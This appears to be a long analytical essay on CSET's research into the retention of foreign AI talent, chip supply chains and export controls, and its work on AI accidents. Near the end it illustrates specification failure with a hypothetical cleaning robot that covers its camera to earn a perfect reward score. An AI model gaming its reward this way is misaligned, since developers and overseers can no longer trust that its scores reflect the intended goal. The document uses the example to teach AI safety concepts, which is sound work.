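| Online career profiles | Jobs and locations over time | Some people are much harder to find than others |
| Dissertations linked to later papers | Country of each author's employer | People who stop publishing disappear |
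| Conference author lists | Where leading researchers work | The sample is small, and secret work is missing |

The NSF survey of new graduates is the most complete, with more than 90 percent responding. Zwetsloot, Feldgoise and Dunham (2020) used it in *Trends in U.S. Intention-to-Stay Rates of International Ph.D. Graduates* to study graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Between 2012 and 2017, 91 percent of Indian graduates, 87 percent of Chinese graduates and 75 percent of graduates with European Union citizenship planned to stay in the United States. The Chinese rate had been 95 percent between 2000 and 2005.

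NSF asks graduates for their citizenship, but career profiles rarely list it, so researchers often use the country of a person's first degree instead. Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2020) could check this shortcut because they surveyed 254 people with AI doctorates from leading American universities for *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent*. Of these, 112 were born outside the United States, but only 97 had earned their first degree abroad, so the shortcut would have classed at least 15 immigrants as American. Birthplace is also an imperfect guide to citizenship, since 8 percent of the group were citizens of a country where they were not born.

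### How many graduates stay

CSET's best-known retention study is *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States*, from December 2019. Lead author Remco Zwetsloot and his team collected career data on 2,000 recent AI doctoral graduates and analyzed 43,000 immigration records. CSET reported that about 90 percent of the international graduates took a job in the United States and more than 80 percent stayed for at least five years.

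More than 90 percent of graduates from China, India, Iran and Taiwan stayed, compared with about 75 percent of Europeans. Of those who left, fewer than one in five went to China, and most moved to American allies and partners, such as Britain, Canada and South Korea. The study covered people who graduated from top programs between 2014 and 2018, so by 2019 CSET could have followed only the earliest graduates for five full years.

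*The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates* (Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2022) was a larger study that used NSF's survey of past graduates to cover a longer period, and it was not limited to AI. Of the 178,000 international students who earned American STEM doctorates between 2000 and 2015, 77 percent were living in the United States in February 2017. The rate was 90 percent for Chinese citizens, 87 percent for Indian citizens and 66 percent for other international graduates.

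Corrigan and colleagues had started with the 2019 survey, which gave the same overall rate. They went back to the 2017 survey because NSF warned that graduates living abroad had been less likely to answer in 2019. Missing people can change a retention rate considerably, as the class of 2014 can illustrate. The study estimated that 12,143 of its international graduates had stayed and 2,024 had left:

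Stay rate = stayers ÷ (stayers + leavers) = 12,143 ÷ 14,167 = 85.7%

Now suppose that the class had 2,000 more members whom nobody could trace. (That number is invented.)

| Treatment of the 2,000 | Calculation | Stay rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 12,143 ÷ 14,167 | 85.7% |
| Count them all as leavers | 12,143 ÷ 16,167 | 75.1% |
| Count half of them as leavers | 13,143 ÷ 16,167 | 81.3% |

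Leaving people out assumes that they stayed at the same rate as everyone else. Aiken and colleagues found evidence against that assumption when they looked for email addresses for nearly 3,500 people with AI doctorates and found 2,325. Only 1 percent of the people they could reach worked in China, compared with 17 percent of those they couldn't. Combining the two groups gives about 220 people in China, or 6 percent of the total. Studying only the reachable group would have missed about nine-tenths of them. Because 6 percent is still a small share, this error doesn't overturn the finding that most graduates stay.

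The gap is bigger for master's students. In 2019 CSET estimated that American universities produced 44,000 international master's graduates a year in AI-related fields, but only 3,000 with doctorates. Connor O'Brien of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, found that half of international master's graduates in all fields stay long-term, compared with three-quarters of those with doctorates. If AI graduates followed the same pattern, about 22,000 of each year's master's graduates would eventually leave, compared with about 750 of those with doctorates.

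CSET concentrated on doctorates partly because the government collected data on them. It knew of no organization that systematically tracked where master's graduates went. In *Is the U.S. losing top tech talent and global competitiveness?*, Zwetsloot urged NSF to extend its surveys to master's graduates.

### Projecting China's doctoral output

Retention matters more to the United States if China is training more people at home. *China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth* (Zwetsloot, Corrigan and colleagues, 2021) projected that Chinese universities would award about 77,000 STEM doctorates in 2025, compared with about 40,000 in the United States. If the U.S. count included only citizens and permanent residents, China's lead would be more than three to one.

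The projection for China was simple. In recent years, Chinese universities had awarded about 93 doctorates for every 100 students who had entered six years earlier. In 2019, 83,134 students entered, and 93 percent of that is about 77,300. (CSET's unrounded ratio gives 77,179.) The United States does not publish equivalent figures on entrants, so the team assumed that the 33,759 doctorates of 2019 would grow by 2.85 percent a year, as enrollment had:

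33,759 × 1.0285⁶ ≈ 39,959

The ratio of 93 is higher than the share of students who finish. Most Chinese doctoral students take three to five years, so most graduates in a given year entered less than six years earlier. Enrollment was rising, so those later classes were larger, which raises the ratio. The team acknowledged that its timing might be too cautious and that fast expansion could lower completion rates.

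China's projected lead also depends heavily on which subjects count:

| Subjects counted | United States, 2025 | China, 2025 | China's total relative to the U.S. |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM, with health sciences | 39,959 | 77,179 | 1.9 times |
| STEM, without health sciences | 35,622 | 59,053 | 1.7 times |
| Science and engineering, with social sciences | 49,538 | 61,326 | 1.2 times |

CSET's headline uses the definition that gives China the largest lead. Chinese statistics group clinical medicine and traditional Chinese medicine with medical research, so some of the graduates counted are practicing doctors. To its credit, CSET published all three versions.

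The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, later published figures for 2022 that allow a partial check of CSET's projections (*America's Innovation Future at Risk Without STEM Growth*, 2025). China awarded 50,970 STEM doctorates that year and the United States 33,820. CSET had projected 55,396 and 36,728. Both totals were about 8 percent lower than projected, so China still awarded about 1.5 times as many as the United States, the ratio CSET had projected. The two organizations may have defined STEM differently, however, so the close match could be partly luck.

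This check does not test CSET's main claim. The biggest jumps in Chinese enrollment came between 2017 and 2019, and CSET expected those students to graduate between 2023 and 2025, after the pandemic had disrupted universities.

Even an accurate forecast of STEM doctorates would be a poor guide to the number of AI researchers, because the total can grow through other fields, such as agriculture. Only 1,987 of the American STEM doctorates in 2019, or 6 percent, were in computer science, and CSET's Chinese data did not separate computer science from other subjects.

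### Asking researchers why they move

Career records show where people went but not why, so Aiken and colleagues emailed their survey between November 2019 and January 2020 to the 2,325 people they could reach. Of the 254 (11 percent) who completed it, 211 worked in the United States and 43 elsewhere.

Sixty percent of the foreign citizens surveyed who worked in the United States had serious difficulties with its immigration system. But those who had left the country cited jobs and family more often than immigration. Of the 43 who had gone abroad, 60 percent called job opportunities there extremely relevant to their decision, 57 percent said the same of family obligations, and 33 percent, or about 14 people, said it of the immigration system. Easier visas would keep some graduates, but many would leave anyway, as Aiken and colleagues acknowledged.

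Overall, 86 percent of respondents said they were not at all likely to ever move to China, but that figure mostly reflects people with no ties to the country. Only 21 respondents were born there, and according to an endnote, 71 percent of them (15 people) thought it at least somewhat likely that they would return someday. Those 15 did not necessarily plan to return.

Aiken and colleagues' sample was probably not as representative as they said. U.S. citizens made up 58 percent of respondents, which the team compared with their 55 percent share of all American STEM doctorates. But in computer science, the closest field to AI, 36 percent of doctoral graduates were domestic students. Academics were also overrepresented. They made up 54 percent of respondents, while CSET's career records for similar graduates showed 34 percent in universities and 60 percent in companies.

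The same people also answered questions about their careers. CSET reported that 82 percent had chosen an American doctoral program for the quality of the education, and 48 percent for the jobs it could lead to. (They could give up to three reasons.)

*Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) also surveyed researchers, this time including those outside the United States. Its 524 respondents had papers at two leading AI conferences. The United States was the most popular destination, followed by Britain, Canada, Switzerland and France.

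### Do foreign researchers still come and stay?

All these surveys date from before the pandemic or soon after it began, and relations between the United States and China have worsened since. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tracked 100 researchers who had earned their first degree in China and were working or studying at American institutions in 2019. All had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

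A headcount can understate the effect of those departures. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to China to found Moonshot AI. Its Kimi models are among the best AI models that anyone can download, and many American startups build on them.

The sample also leaves out everyone who never came to the United States, so a retention study can't show whether the country is attracting fewer researchers. The share of sampled NeurIPS authors who had earned their first degree in China rose from 29 percent in 2019 to nearly half in 2022. Over the same period, the share of authors working at American institutions fell from 59 to 42 percent, while the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 percent. Sheehan and Zhuang concluded that the United States was keeping the Chinese researchers it already had but probably attracting fewer new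 ones.

Retention looks weaker in the largest recent study, *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which linked the dissertations of about 800,000 STEM graduates from 1980 to 2019 to their later papers. About 10 percent had left the United States within five years and 25 percent within 15 years. In AI, the 15-year figure was between 20 and 30 percent.

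These percentages include American citizens, so they are not directly comparable with CSET's. The two sets of results seem to differ, although Shvadron and colleagues called them consistent. CSET found that 27 percent of the international graduates from 2000 to 2003 had left by 2017. Since foreigners earn a little over 40 percent of these doctorates, those who left make up only about 11 or 12 percent of all graduates. To reach 25 percent, nearly a quarter of the Americans would also have had to emigrate, which is hard to believe.

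The most likely explanation is that Shvadron and colleagues counted only people with at least five linked papers. This excludes graduates who join American companies and stop publishing, but keeps those who become professors in Beijing, so their rates probably overstate departures. Surveys probably understate departures when people abroad don't respond. The true figure for foreign graduates is probably between the two.

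None of these studies captures the full effect of recent American policy. *Brain Freeze* (Clemens, Neufeld and Nice, 2025) describes new federal measures meant to sharply reduce the number of foreign students. It considers the effects of a hypothetical, lasting one-third drop in the number of foreign STEM graduates.

### Immigration advice and research security

CSET has used its findings mainly to argue for easier immigration. In 2019 it recommended that Congress write into law Optional Practical Training, a program that lets foreign students work after graduating. It also proposed a visa for entrepreneurs and an end to numerical limits on green cards for graduates in high demand. Current law limits citizens of any one country to 7 percent of the green cards awarded each year. Corrigan and colleagues cited a projection that Indians who applied in 2020 would wait more than 80 years.

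Others have used CSET's figures for the same purpose. *High-Skilled Immigration*, from the Washington think tank the Institute for Progress, cites CSET's estimate that 72 percent of a group of immigrant startup founders had first come on student visas.

People concerned with research security have a different worry, that a foreign scientist could pass valuable or secret knowledge to another government. Retention rates don't measure this risk. One person who leaves with the design of a sensitive system could do more harm than a thousand who leave with ordinary skills, and someone who stays can also pass on secrets. Jack Corrigan told Axios in 2022 that research security was still a concern even though the data didn't support fears of a mass departure.

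The rates are more useful for judging broad restrictions. If 90 percent of Chinese doctoral graduates stay, a ban on Chinese students would keep out nine future U.S. residents for every person who would have taken an American education home. CSET therefore recommended narrower measures, such as studying how foreign governments acquire technology, coordinating with allies, and requiring more disclosure from foreign talent-recruitment programs.

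A deeper objection is that this way of thinking treats scientists as state property. CSET's 2021 study of doctorates called STEM talent "an increasingly critical national asset." ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI?* (2025) described competition for AI researchers as largely zero-sum, counting each Chinese-born researcher who comes to the United States as a loss for China. Officials who think this way can easily start to suspect Chinese scientists, because they see them as assets that might change hands.

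That suspicion has already done harm. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage, in February 2022 after accusations of racial profiling. Sheehan and Zhuang noted that many high-profile cases against Chinese researchers had collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent felt that the U.S. government had racially profiled them.

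CSET's defenders can argue that its data have mostly helped these scientists. Corrigan and colleagues used the data to argue that fears of a "reverse brain drain" to China were largely unfounded, at least for people with STEM doctorates. Shvadron and colleagues found evidence against the zero-sum view. Before scientists emigrated, American patent holders made about 70 percent of the patent citations to their work. For work published after they left, the American share was still about 50 percent, and their new country's share was about 10 percent.

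An argument against restricting Chinese graduates that relies on high retention rates holds only while those rates stay high. If half of the graduates began going home, the same reasoning would support restrictions on all of them, including those who wanted to stay. Studies that classify people by their first degree or their citizenship at graduation add to the problem, because they continue to count people as Chinese after they become American citizens. By 2017, about two-thirds of the international graduates from 2000 to 2003 who had stayed in the United States were American citizens.

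## Tracing the supply chain for AI chips

Advanced AI systems run on specialized chips, and only a few companies in a few countries can build the machines that make those chips. CSET began studying this industry in 2019, its first year, because governments can block the sale of these large machines to a rival more easily than they can stop it from copying an algorithm.

### Why AI needs special chips

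Saif Khan, the patent attorney who taught himself the industry, wrote CSET's *AI Chips* with Alexander Mann in 2020. They argued that AI software, data and algorithms are poor targets for controls, which leaves hardware. Their case also depended on showing that a country without the best chips couldn't get by with ordinary or older ones.

From the 1960s to the 2010s, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a trend known as Moore's Law. Anyone who wanted more speed could wait for the next general-purpose processor, and huge sales kept those processors cheap. As the doubling slowed, each new processor brought a smaller gain in speed, while demand for AI grew large enough to support chips designed for it.

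AI systems perform vast numbers of identical calculations that don't depend on one another. An AI chip does many of them at once, while an ordinary processor works through them in sequence. AI chips also use less precise numbers, which need fewer transistors, and get data from memory faster. Khan and Mann estimated that AI chips were tens to thousands of times more efficient than ordinary processors, and that a thousandfold advantage was equivalent to 26 years of improvement under Moore's Law.

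Older AI chips have larger transistors that use more power, so a developer who bought them to save money would soon spend the savings on electricity. Khan and Mann estimated that using older chips would multiply cost and delay by ten or more. Training a leading system already cost tens of millions of dollars, so they concluded that staying at the frontier without current AI chips was "virtually impossible."

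Khan and Mann's argument is about cost, so it is weaker against a government that will pay ten times more or a company that learns to train with fewer chips. The success of Moonshot AI's Kimi models doesn't refute it, because Chinese developers have had ways to use American chips. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence* noted that U.S. rules did not stop them from renting computing power from cloud services. Nvidia also sold China a permitted chip, the H20, which IFP's *The H20 Problem* called a mistake the government should correct.

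### Dividing production into steps

Making one chip often takes more than 1,000 steps and 70 or more border crossings, according to Khan, Mann and Peterson (2021) in *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*. To find the steps that governments could target with controls, they divided production into design, fabrication, and a final stage of assembly, testing and packaging. They then listed the inputs to these stages, including materials, machines, design software, and core IP, which consists of reusable pieces of chip design that companies license from one another.

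Most of the important machines are for fabrication, which builds chips on a silicon disc called a wafer, one layer at a time:

1. A deposition tool coats the wafer with a thin film.
2. A machine called a track adds a light-sensitive chemical.
3. A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate, and the light dissolves parts of the chemical.
4. An etching tool carves the resulting pattern into the film.
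5. Other tools clean the wafer and flatten it for the next layer.

For each segment of the industry, Khan and colleagues estimated its share of the total value of chips and the market share of companies headquartered in each country. Multiplying the two gives a country's contribution from that segment, and the last column shows China's.

| Segment | Share of total value | U.S. market share | China's market share | China's contribution (points) |
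|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 38.4% | 33% | 7% | 2.69 |
| Design | 29.8% | 47% | 5% | 1.49 |
| Fabrication tools | 14.9% | 44% | 1% | 0.15 |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | 9.6% | 28% | 14% | 1.34 |
| Wafers | 2.5% | 0% | 4% | 0.10 |
| Assembly, testing and packaging tools | 2.4% | 23% | 9% | 0.22 |
| Design software | 1.5% | 96% | under 1% | under 0.02 |
| Core IP | 0.9% | 52% | 2% | 0.02 |
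| Total | 100% | 39% | 6% | about 6 |

Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Europe contributed another 53 percent, so the United States and its allies accounted for 92 percent of the value.

These totals are a poor guide to leverage, because a cheap input can still be essential. Design software accounts for only 1.5 percent of the value, but nobody can lay out billions of transistors by hand, and American companies sell almost all of it. So Khan and colleagues also rated each country's ability to make each item. They called an item a chokepoint for China if advanced chips require it, only the United States and its allies make it, and China had little or no ability to make it. The ratings were the team's judgments, so readers can't recalculate them as they can the totals.

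### Lithography in numbers

Khan and colleagues considered lithography the most important chokepoint for China. Lithography machines use light to draw circuits, and light with a shorter wavelength can draw finer ones. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The next most advanced, argon fluoride (ArF) immersion machines, use 193-nanometer light, and only ASML and Japan's Nikon sold them.

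The table combines the team's sales figures for 2019 with the split between ASML and Nikon that Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* takes from CSET's data.

| Equipment | Worldwide sales, 2019 | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| EUV | $3.1 billion | ASML 100% |
| ArF immersion | $5.8 billion | ASML 91%, Nikon 9% |
| Dry ArF | $0.8 billion | ASML 57%, Nikon 43% |
| Older types (KrF and i-line) | $1.7 billion | ASML, Canon, Nikon |
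| Tracks | $2.1 billion | Tokyo Electron, Screen |
| Mask-making and specialty machines | $0.7 billion | Various |
| Total | $14.2 billion | |

EUV and ArF immersion machines accounted for 63 percent of this spending, and ASML sold about 94 percent of them by value. Chinese companies had a measurable share of only two markets, with 2.8 percent of i-line machines and 0.7 percent of tracks. Their share of all lithography equipment was therefore tiny:

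($690 million × 2.8%) + ($2.1 billion × 0.7%) ≈ $34 million, or 0.2% of $14.2 billion

Money alone would not quickly close China's gap in lithography, which demands more precision than any other step in chipmaking. An EUV machine has about 100,000 parts. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's leading lithography company, planned to introduce an immersion machine by 2021 or 2022. But Khan and colleagues warned that turning a prototype into a reliable factory tool can take years, and that Chinese factories weren't yet using even SMEE's simpler machines for mass production.

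Their caution proved right. By 2024 SMEE had only 4 percent of the market for i-line machines, an old type. In July 2026 a different company, state-owned and based in Shanghai, started producing immersion machines, according to *China's Chips Sold $240 Billion in a Year, but the Share Is Only 6%?* (2026), a commentary from the Chinese news site Phoenix. The company planned to make about five that year and 20 the next, and its first customers still had to test the machines on their production lines.

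### What a company's headquarters can hide

Khan and colleagues assigned every sale to the country where the seller has its headquarters, and they acknowledged that this might not fully reflect a country's strength. CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints*, from May 2022, shows how much of a company's work can take place outside its home country. Applied Materials, the biggest American toolmaker, said that about half of its manufacturing took place in Singapore. At KLA, the third-largest, the overseas share of floor space at major sites grew from zero in 2005 to 67 percent in 2020.

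Ordinary U.S. export rules usually don't stop a company from shipping a machine to China from a foreign factory. Washington can extend its rules to foreign-made goods that rely on American technology, but that gives manufacturers a reason to design products without it. Mapping the supply chain by where companies are headquartered can therefore overstate American control.

The same method understates American and German influence over ASML's machines. TrendForce (2025) reported that the company makes only about 15 percent of the parts in an EUV machine. ASML depends on Germany's Zeiss for the optics, and some of the research behind advanced lithography took place in the United States. The method counts the sale of a machine as Dutch, although other governments could also block it.

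Ownership also complicates assigning companies to countries. Beijing E-Town, a Chinese state-backed investor, bought the US-based company Mattson Technology in 2016. In 2021 Khan and colleagues still listed Mattson as American and called rapid thermal processing tools, one of its main products, a chokepoint for China. In its newer data, CSET assigns each company to the country of its ultimate parent, so Mattson now counts as Chinese. Mattson accounts for most of China's 35 percent share of the small market for dry stripping tools, so that share is a poor measure of what engineers in China can build.

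Phoenix pointed out that China's chip industry reported $240 billion in revenue for 2025, while Chinese companies had about 6 percent of the world market. The two figures are calculated differently. The $240 billion combines the revenue of designers, factories and packaging companies, so the same chip can be counted several times. The market share covers chip sales by companies headquartered in China.

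### Chinese toolmakers since 2019

CSET turned the 2021 study into a public website, the Supply Chain Explorer, which the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) launched in October 2022. Users can click on a step to see what it does, which inputs it needs, and who sells them. A filter highlights concentrated markets. According to ETO's *Supply Chain Explorer* documentation, an input gets the darkest shade if companies from one country have more than 75 percent of the market, and a lighter shade if it takes two or three countries to reach 75 percent. Based on the 2019 figures above, ArF immersion machines get the darkest shade and dry ArF machines get the lighter one.

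A large market share doesn't necessarily give a country leverage. Lin found that Japan had 88 percent of the market for machines that carry wafers around a factory, but these machines are simple enough that other countries could probably make more of them if they had to.

In July 2025 CSET replaced most of the Explorer's 2019 data with figures for 2024, added the market shares of individual companies, and published an analysis of China's gains. Hanna Dohmen and Jacob Feldgoise added another year of data in *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026).

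| Tools | Change in China's world share, 2019–2024 | China's world share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical mechanical planarization (flattening) | +8 points | 12.6% |
| Etch and clean | +6 points | 10.2% |
| Deposition | +6 points | 9.8% |
| Lithography | Near zero | 0.2% |

China's share of the lithography market is about what it was in 2019, although CSET has changed some of its categories since then. China has gained share in other types of equipment, but unevenly. In 2024 Chinese companies still had less than 1 percent of the market for atomic layer deposition, which builds up films one layer of atoms at a time and is vital for the most advanced chips. In 2025 China also lost market share in every major category of assembly, testing and packaging tools.

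CSET gets most of these figures from TechInsights, a research company that collects revenue data from toolmakers and fills gaps with its own modeling. Revenue lags behind technical progress because a company has to develop a machine before it can sell many. The data also leave out machines that a conglomerate builds only for itself. This could be an important omission for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, which has significant influence over core technologies and inputs for chipmaking, according to American Affairs.

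World market shares are also a poor measure of how far Chinese factories have replaced foreign tools. Yole Group's *China’s semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* (2026) estimated that domestic companies' share of China's equipment market rose from 8 percent in 2021 to 23.2 percent in 2025. *One in Three Tools in China's Chip Factories Is "Made in China"* (Lee, 2026) put domestic companies' share of spending on new equipment at 23 percent, but their share of installed machines at 35 percent. Chinese machines are probably cheaper on average, which would explain why their share of installed machines is higher than their share of spending.

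Phoenix put the domestic share of lithography at 18 percent, mostly low-end and packaging machines. This can't be a share of spending if CSET's worldwide figure of 0.2 percent is even roughly right. Tom's Hardware noted in *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped* that ASML expected about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China. If China accounted for the same share of the world lithography market, 18 percent of its spending would be 3.6 percent of the world total.

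### The law that subsidizes American chip factories

In a letter to supporters, Dewey Murdick, then CSET's executive director, claimed that the center's early chip research "laid part of the groundwork" for the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided about $52 billion for the American chip industry. This is CSET's assessment of its own work, but it is modest enough to be plausible.

CSET published its main supply chain study in January 2021, too late to inspire the subsidies, which Congress first authorized in a defense law enacted on January 1 of that year. Khan's earlier papers could have helped persuade officials that chips mattered. CSET had more time to influence how the government would fund and run the program. Between the authorization and the 2022 act, it published advice on construction permits, which kinds of factory to subsidize, and where the workers would come from.

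Many others were working on the same problem. The U.S. International Trade Commission examined American toolmakers in *The Health and Competitiveness of the SME Industry* (2019), and the Congressional Research Service briefed lawmakers on chip policy in Platzer and Sargent's *Semiconductors* (2020). The companies that stood to receive funding also made their case, including in the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Risks in the Semiconductor Manufacturing and Advanced Packaging Supply Chain* (2021), submitted to a White House review. The chip shortage during the pandemic gave all of them a more receptive audience.

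The evidence that officials' advisers used CSET's research afterward is stronger. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) cites both the 2021 study and a later CSET paper on American chip manufacturing. Citations show that CSET became a standard reference on the subject, but not that a law would have been different without it.

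### The export controls of October 2022

CSET has a stronger link to the October 2022 export controls, which restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Almost three years earlier, Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, had identified lithography equipment as a key constraint on China's chipmaking and discussed coordinated export controls. CSET had therefore already published the policy's central idea, that controlling chips and chipmaking equipment could slow a rival's AI.

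Three people went from CSET to the White House: Buchanan, who helped design the controls; Matheny; and Khan, who joined the National Security Council. This is the best evidence of CSET's influence, because they brought the research with them and could act on it. But once in government, they also had classified information and instructions from elected officials, so they might have reached the same policy without CSET's reports.

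The timing weakens other apparent connections between CSET and the export controls. Weinstein later worked for the Commerce Department, which enforces the controls, but she was still at CSET four months after they took effect. Alan Estevez, who oversaw export controls as under secretary of commerce, joined CSET's advisory board only in October 2025. The Supply Chain Explorer came out 12 days after the rules.

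The government had used this approach before. It put the Chinese memory-chip maker Fujian Jinhua on a trade blacklist, and in 2020 it added SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, and applied an especially strict policy to tools for the most advanced chips.

On one important point, the government did the opposite of what CSET had advised. *Preserving the Chokepoints* urged the United States not to act alone on chipmaking equipment and to build a small group of allied countries that could impose controls together. Five months later the United States acted first, and Japan and the Netherlands announced their own controls in 2023. The United States would probably have brought in the allies first if CSET had simply dictated the policy, as some critics suggest.

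### Does chip research feed an arms race?

CSET's chip research can look like a guide to the pursuit of superiority that Open Philanthropy had warned against, because it identifies where Washington could restrict the supply chain to hold China back. Chinese leaders who cannot buy the best chips have more reason to see AI as a contest they must win and less reason to cooperate on safety. American developers can then cite Chinese competition as a reason not to slow down.

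CSET's own evidence supports part of this objection. Its 2025 analysis found that American and allied controls had accelerated China's push to make its own chipmaking tools. Chinese industry insiders told Yicai Global much the same and added that dozens of companies were now making nearly identical products (*China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say*, 2026). Beijing has reportedly told chipmakers to buy at least half of their new production equipment from domestic suppliers (van Gerven, *China’s chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*, 2026).

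That shows there is a race in chipmaking, but not that Chinese AI companies became less careful, which is the part of the objection that matters most for accidents. A company with fewer chips might skip safety tests to save computing power, or it might take longer to build dangerous systems. Figures on tool sales can't show which effect is larger.

Defenders of the controls can also say that Beijing would have done much of this anyway. China had already made chips a priority in its 2015 "Made in China 2025" plan, and had set up a national chip investment fund before that. The controls probably did make Chinese factories more willing to buy worse machines from domestic suppliers.

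A stronger reply is that the controls buy time. Dohmen told CNBC in 2025 that China still lagged significantly in chip manufacturing because of the limits on equipment. Lithography supports her view, though Chinese companies' share of that market, about 0.2 percent, was similar before the controls. The controls made this existing weakness matter more by keeping ASML's best machines out of Chinese factories. TrendForce still saw no near-term Chinese threat to ASML in its July 2026 assessment, *Geopolitics & Lithography*.

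It is uncertain how long export controls can delay China. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in September 2026 that China would have advanced lithography machines by 2030, while Zeiss estimated that EUV would take about 15 years. Phoenix observed that they may have been talking about different machines, and that both oppose controls and have businesses to protect. A lead makes AI safer only if someone uses it for safety. An American company that is two years ahead can use that time to test its systems or to get further ahead.

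Some supporters of controls hope to use them as leverage. Khan and Mann wrote that CSET would look for points of control that could help AI increase "global stability," and CSET's summary of the 2021 study mentions using the advantage to promote beneficial uses of technology. In principle, the United States could relax some restrictions in return for Chinese commitments on safety. That would require Washington to be willing to bargain over the controls and Beijing to believe that it was.

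Leverage also shrinks as China finds substitutes. Yole Group expects Chinese suppliers to have 39 percent of their home market by 2030. China and the American chip industry also depend on each other. China supplies more than 5 percent of American chipmakers' equipment and materials and has about 90 percent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, according to Ruberry's *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (2026). American toolmakers also need Chinese customers. Lam Research earned $2.89 billion in China in the quarter ending in September 2026, or 35 percent of its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026). Lam said U.S. export rules had already reduced its sales there.

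The evidence therefore favors narrow controls over broad ones. Restrictions on lithography cover machines that China can't yet replace. Washington has also restricted deposition and etching tools, but Chinese companies have gained market share in both, and CSET expects them to spend some of the new revenue on research into better machines. If the purpose of controls is to gain time or bargaining power, restricting these easier-to-replace tools seems to use up that advantage fastest.

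Buyers can also get around the rules. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* describes Chinese purchases of American equipment through Southeast Asian countries. Alex Rubin, a former China analyst at the CIA, favored adding controls on components, because Chinese toolmakers still rely on many of the same parts suppliers as their foreign rivals. Those controls would create a new chokepoint, but perhaps only briefly. An industry executive in the same article said that Chinese versions of every foreign tool, material and component already exist, even if they don't perform as well or last as long.

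## CSET's work on AI accidents and loss of control

CSET has written about AI accidents since 2020 and about the risks of frontier AI since 2023, but both have been a small part of its output. CSET said in its annual report for 2023 that it had produced more than 250 reports since its founding. Helen Toner worked on much of the safety research, and CSET's page about her lists about seven reports on AI safety from those years, just under 3 percent of the total.

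The page leaves out work by colleagues, so the true share is higher. In 2023 CSET's Assessment line of research, one of five, covered AI accidents, testing, standards, auditing and regulation. That year Mia Hoffmann and Heather Frase published *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, which proposed a way to define, track and classify the harm AI systems were already causing. Better records would help officials regulate existing products, but would be less useful for understanding dangers that had not yet harmed anyone.

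### Explaining how machine learning fails

In June 2020 Toner and Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, wrote for Brookings TechStream that machine learning was "a risky choice" in high-stakes settings. They offered rules of thumb for judging how likely a system was to fail. In 2021 Toner and Tim Rudner began *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of introductory papers for policymakers. After an overview, they covered three problems:

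- **Robustness** is a system's ability to keep working in unfamiliar conditions or when someone is trying to fool it. An attacker can sometimes change an image so slightly that a person notices nothing, yet the system mistakes a stop sign for something else.
- **Interpretability** is how well people can work out why a system produced a particular result. A hospital that can't tell why a model flagged a patient has trouble knowing when to overrule it.
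- **Specification** is the problem of giving a system the goal its designers actually have in mind. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt could earn a perfect score by covering its camera.

Specification is the closest of these to misalignment, because a badly written goal can lead a system to pursue something its developers never wanted. A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. If the exit is always a green door during training, a robot rewarded for leaving the building may learn to look for green doors.

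Zachary Arnold and Toner turned this material into a policy argument in *AI Accidents: An Emerging Threat* (2021). They argued that malfunctions would do more damage as more organizations used machine learning, citing evidence from newly deployed AI systems and older technologies. The argument doesn't depend on AI becoming much more capable, so an official who doubted predictions about superhuman machines could still accept it.

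In June 2024, CSET added a fifth *Key Concepts* paper, on getting AI systems to report their uncertainty reliably. A system that detects when it is likely to be wrong can hand the decision to a person.

### Paying outsiders for technical research

CSET had few people who could run experiments on AI systems, but it could pay others to do so through its Foundational Research Grants program, which Toner directed. CSET's 2023 annual report listed three topics that the program had funded: securing AI against adversaries, ensuring that increasingly general-purpose systems operate as intended, and letting outsiders examine AI systems that companies keep private. The second topic is very close to research on misalignment.

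One grant supported a study by the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory on how to measure the reliability of machine learning and whether those measures predict how a system performs in the real world. If they don't, a company could pass required tests and still release a dangerous product.

The grants meant that CSET could support technical safety research without hiring enough staff to run a laboratory. The program also held workshops for policymakers and technical experts. CSET's 2023 report describes the program in one paragraph and gives no dollar figure, so its size is hard to compare with the rest of the center's work. CSET still listed the program on its website in September 2026, but none of the team summaries in its annual report for 2025 mentions it.

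### Counting research on AI safety

CSET has also used its data tools to study safety research. In early 2022 it used the Map of Science for a brief on three areas of the field, including robustness. It later built its AI safety classifier and published the labels, which anyone can use to count safety papers by year, country or institution.

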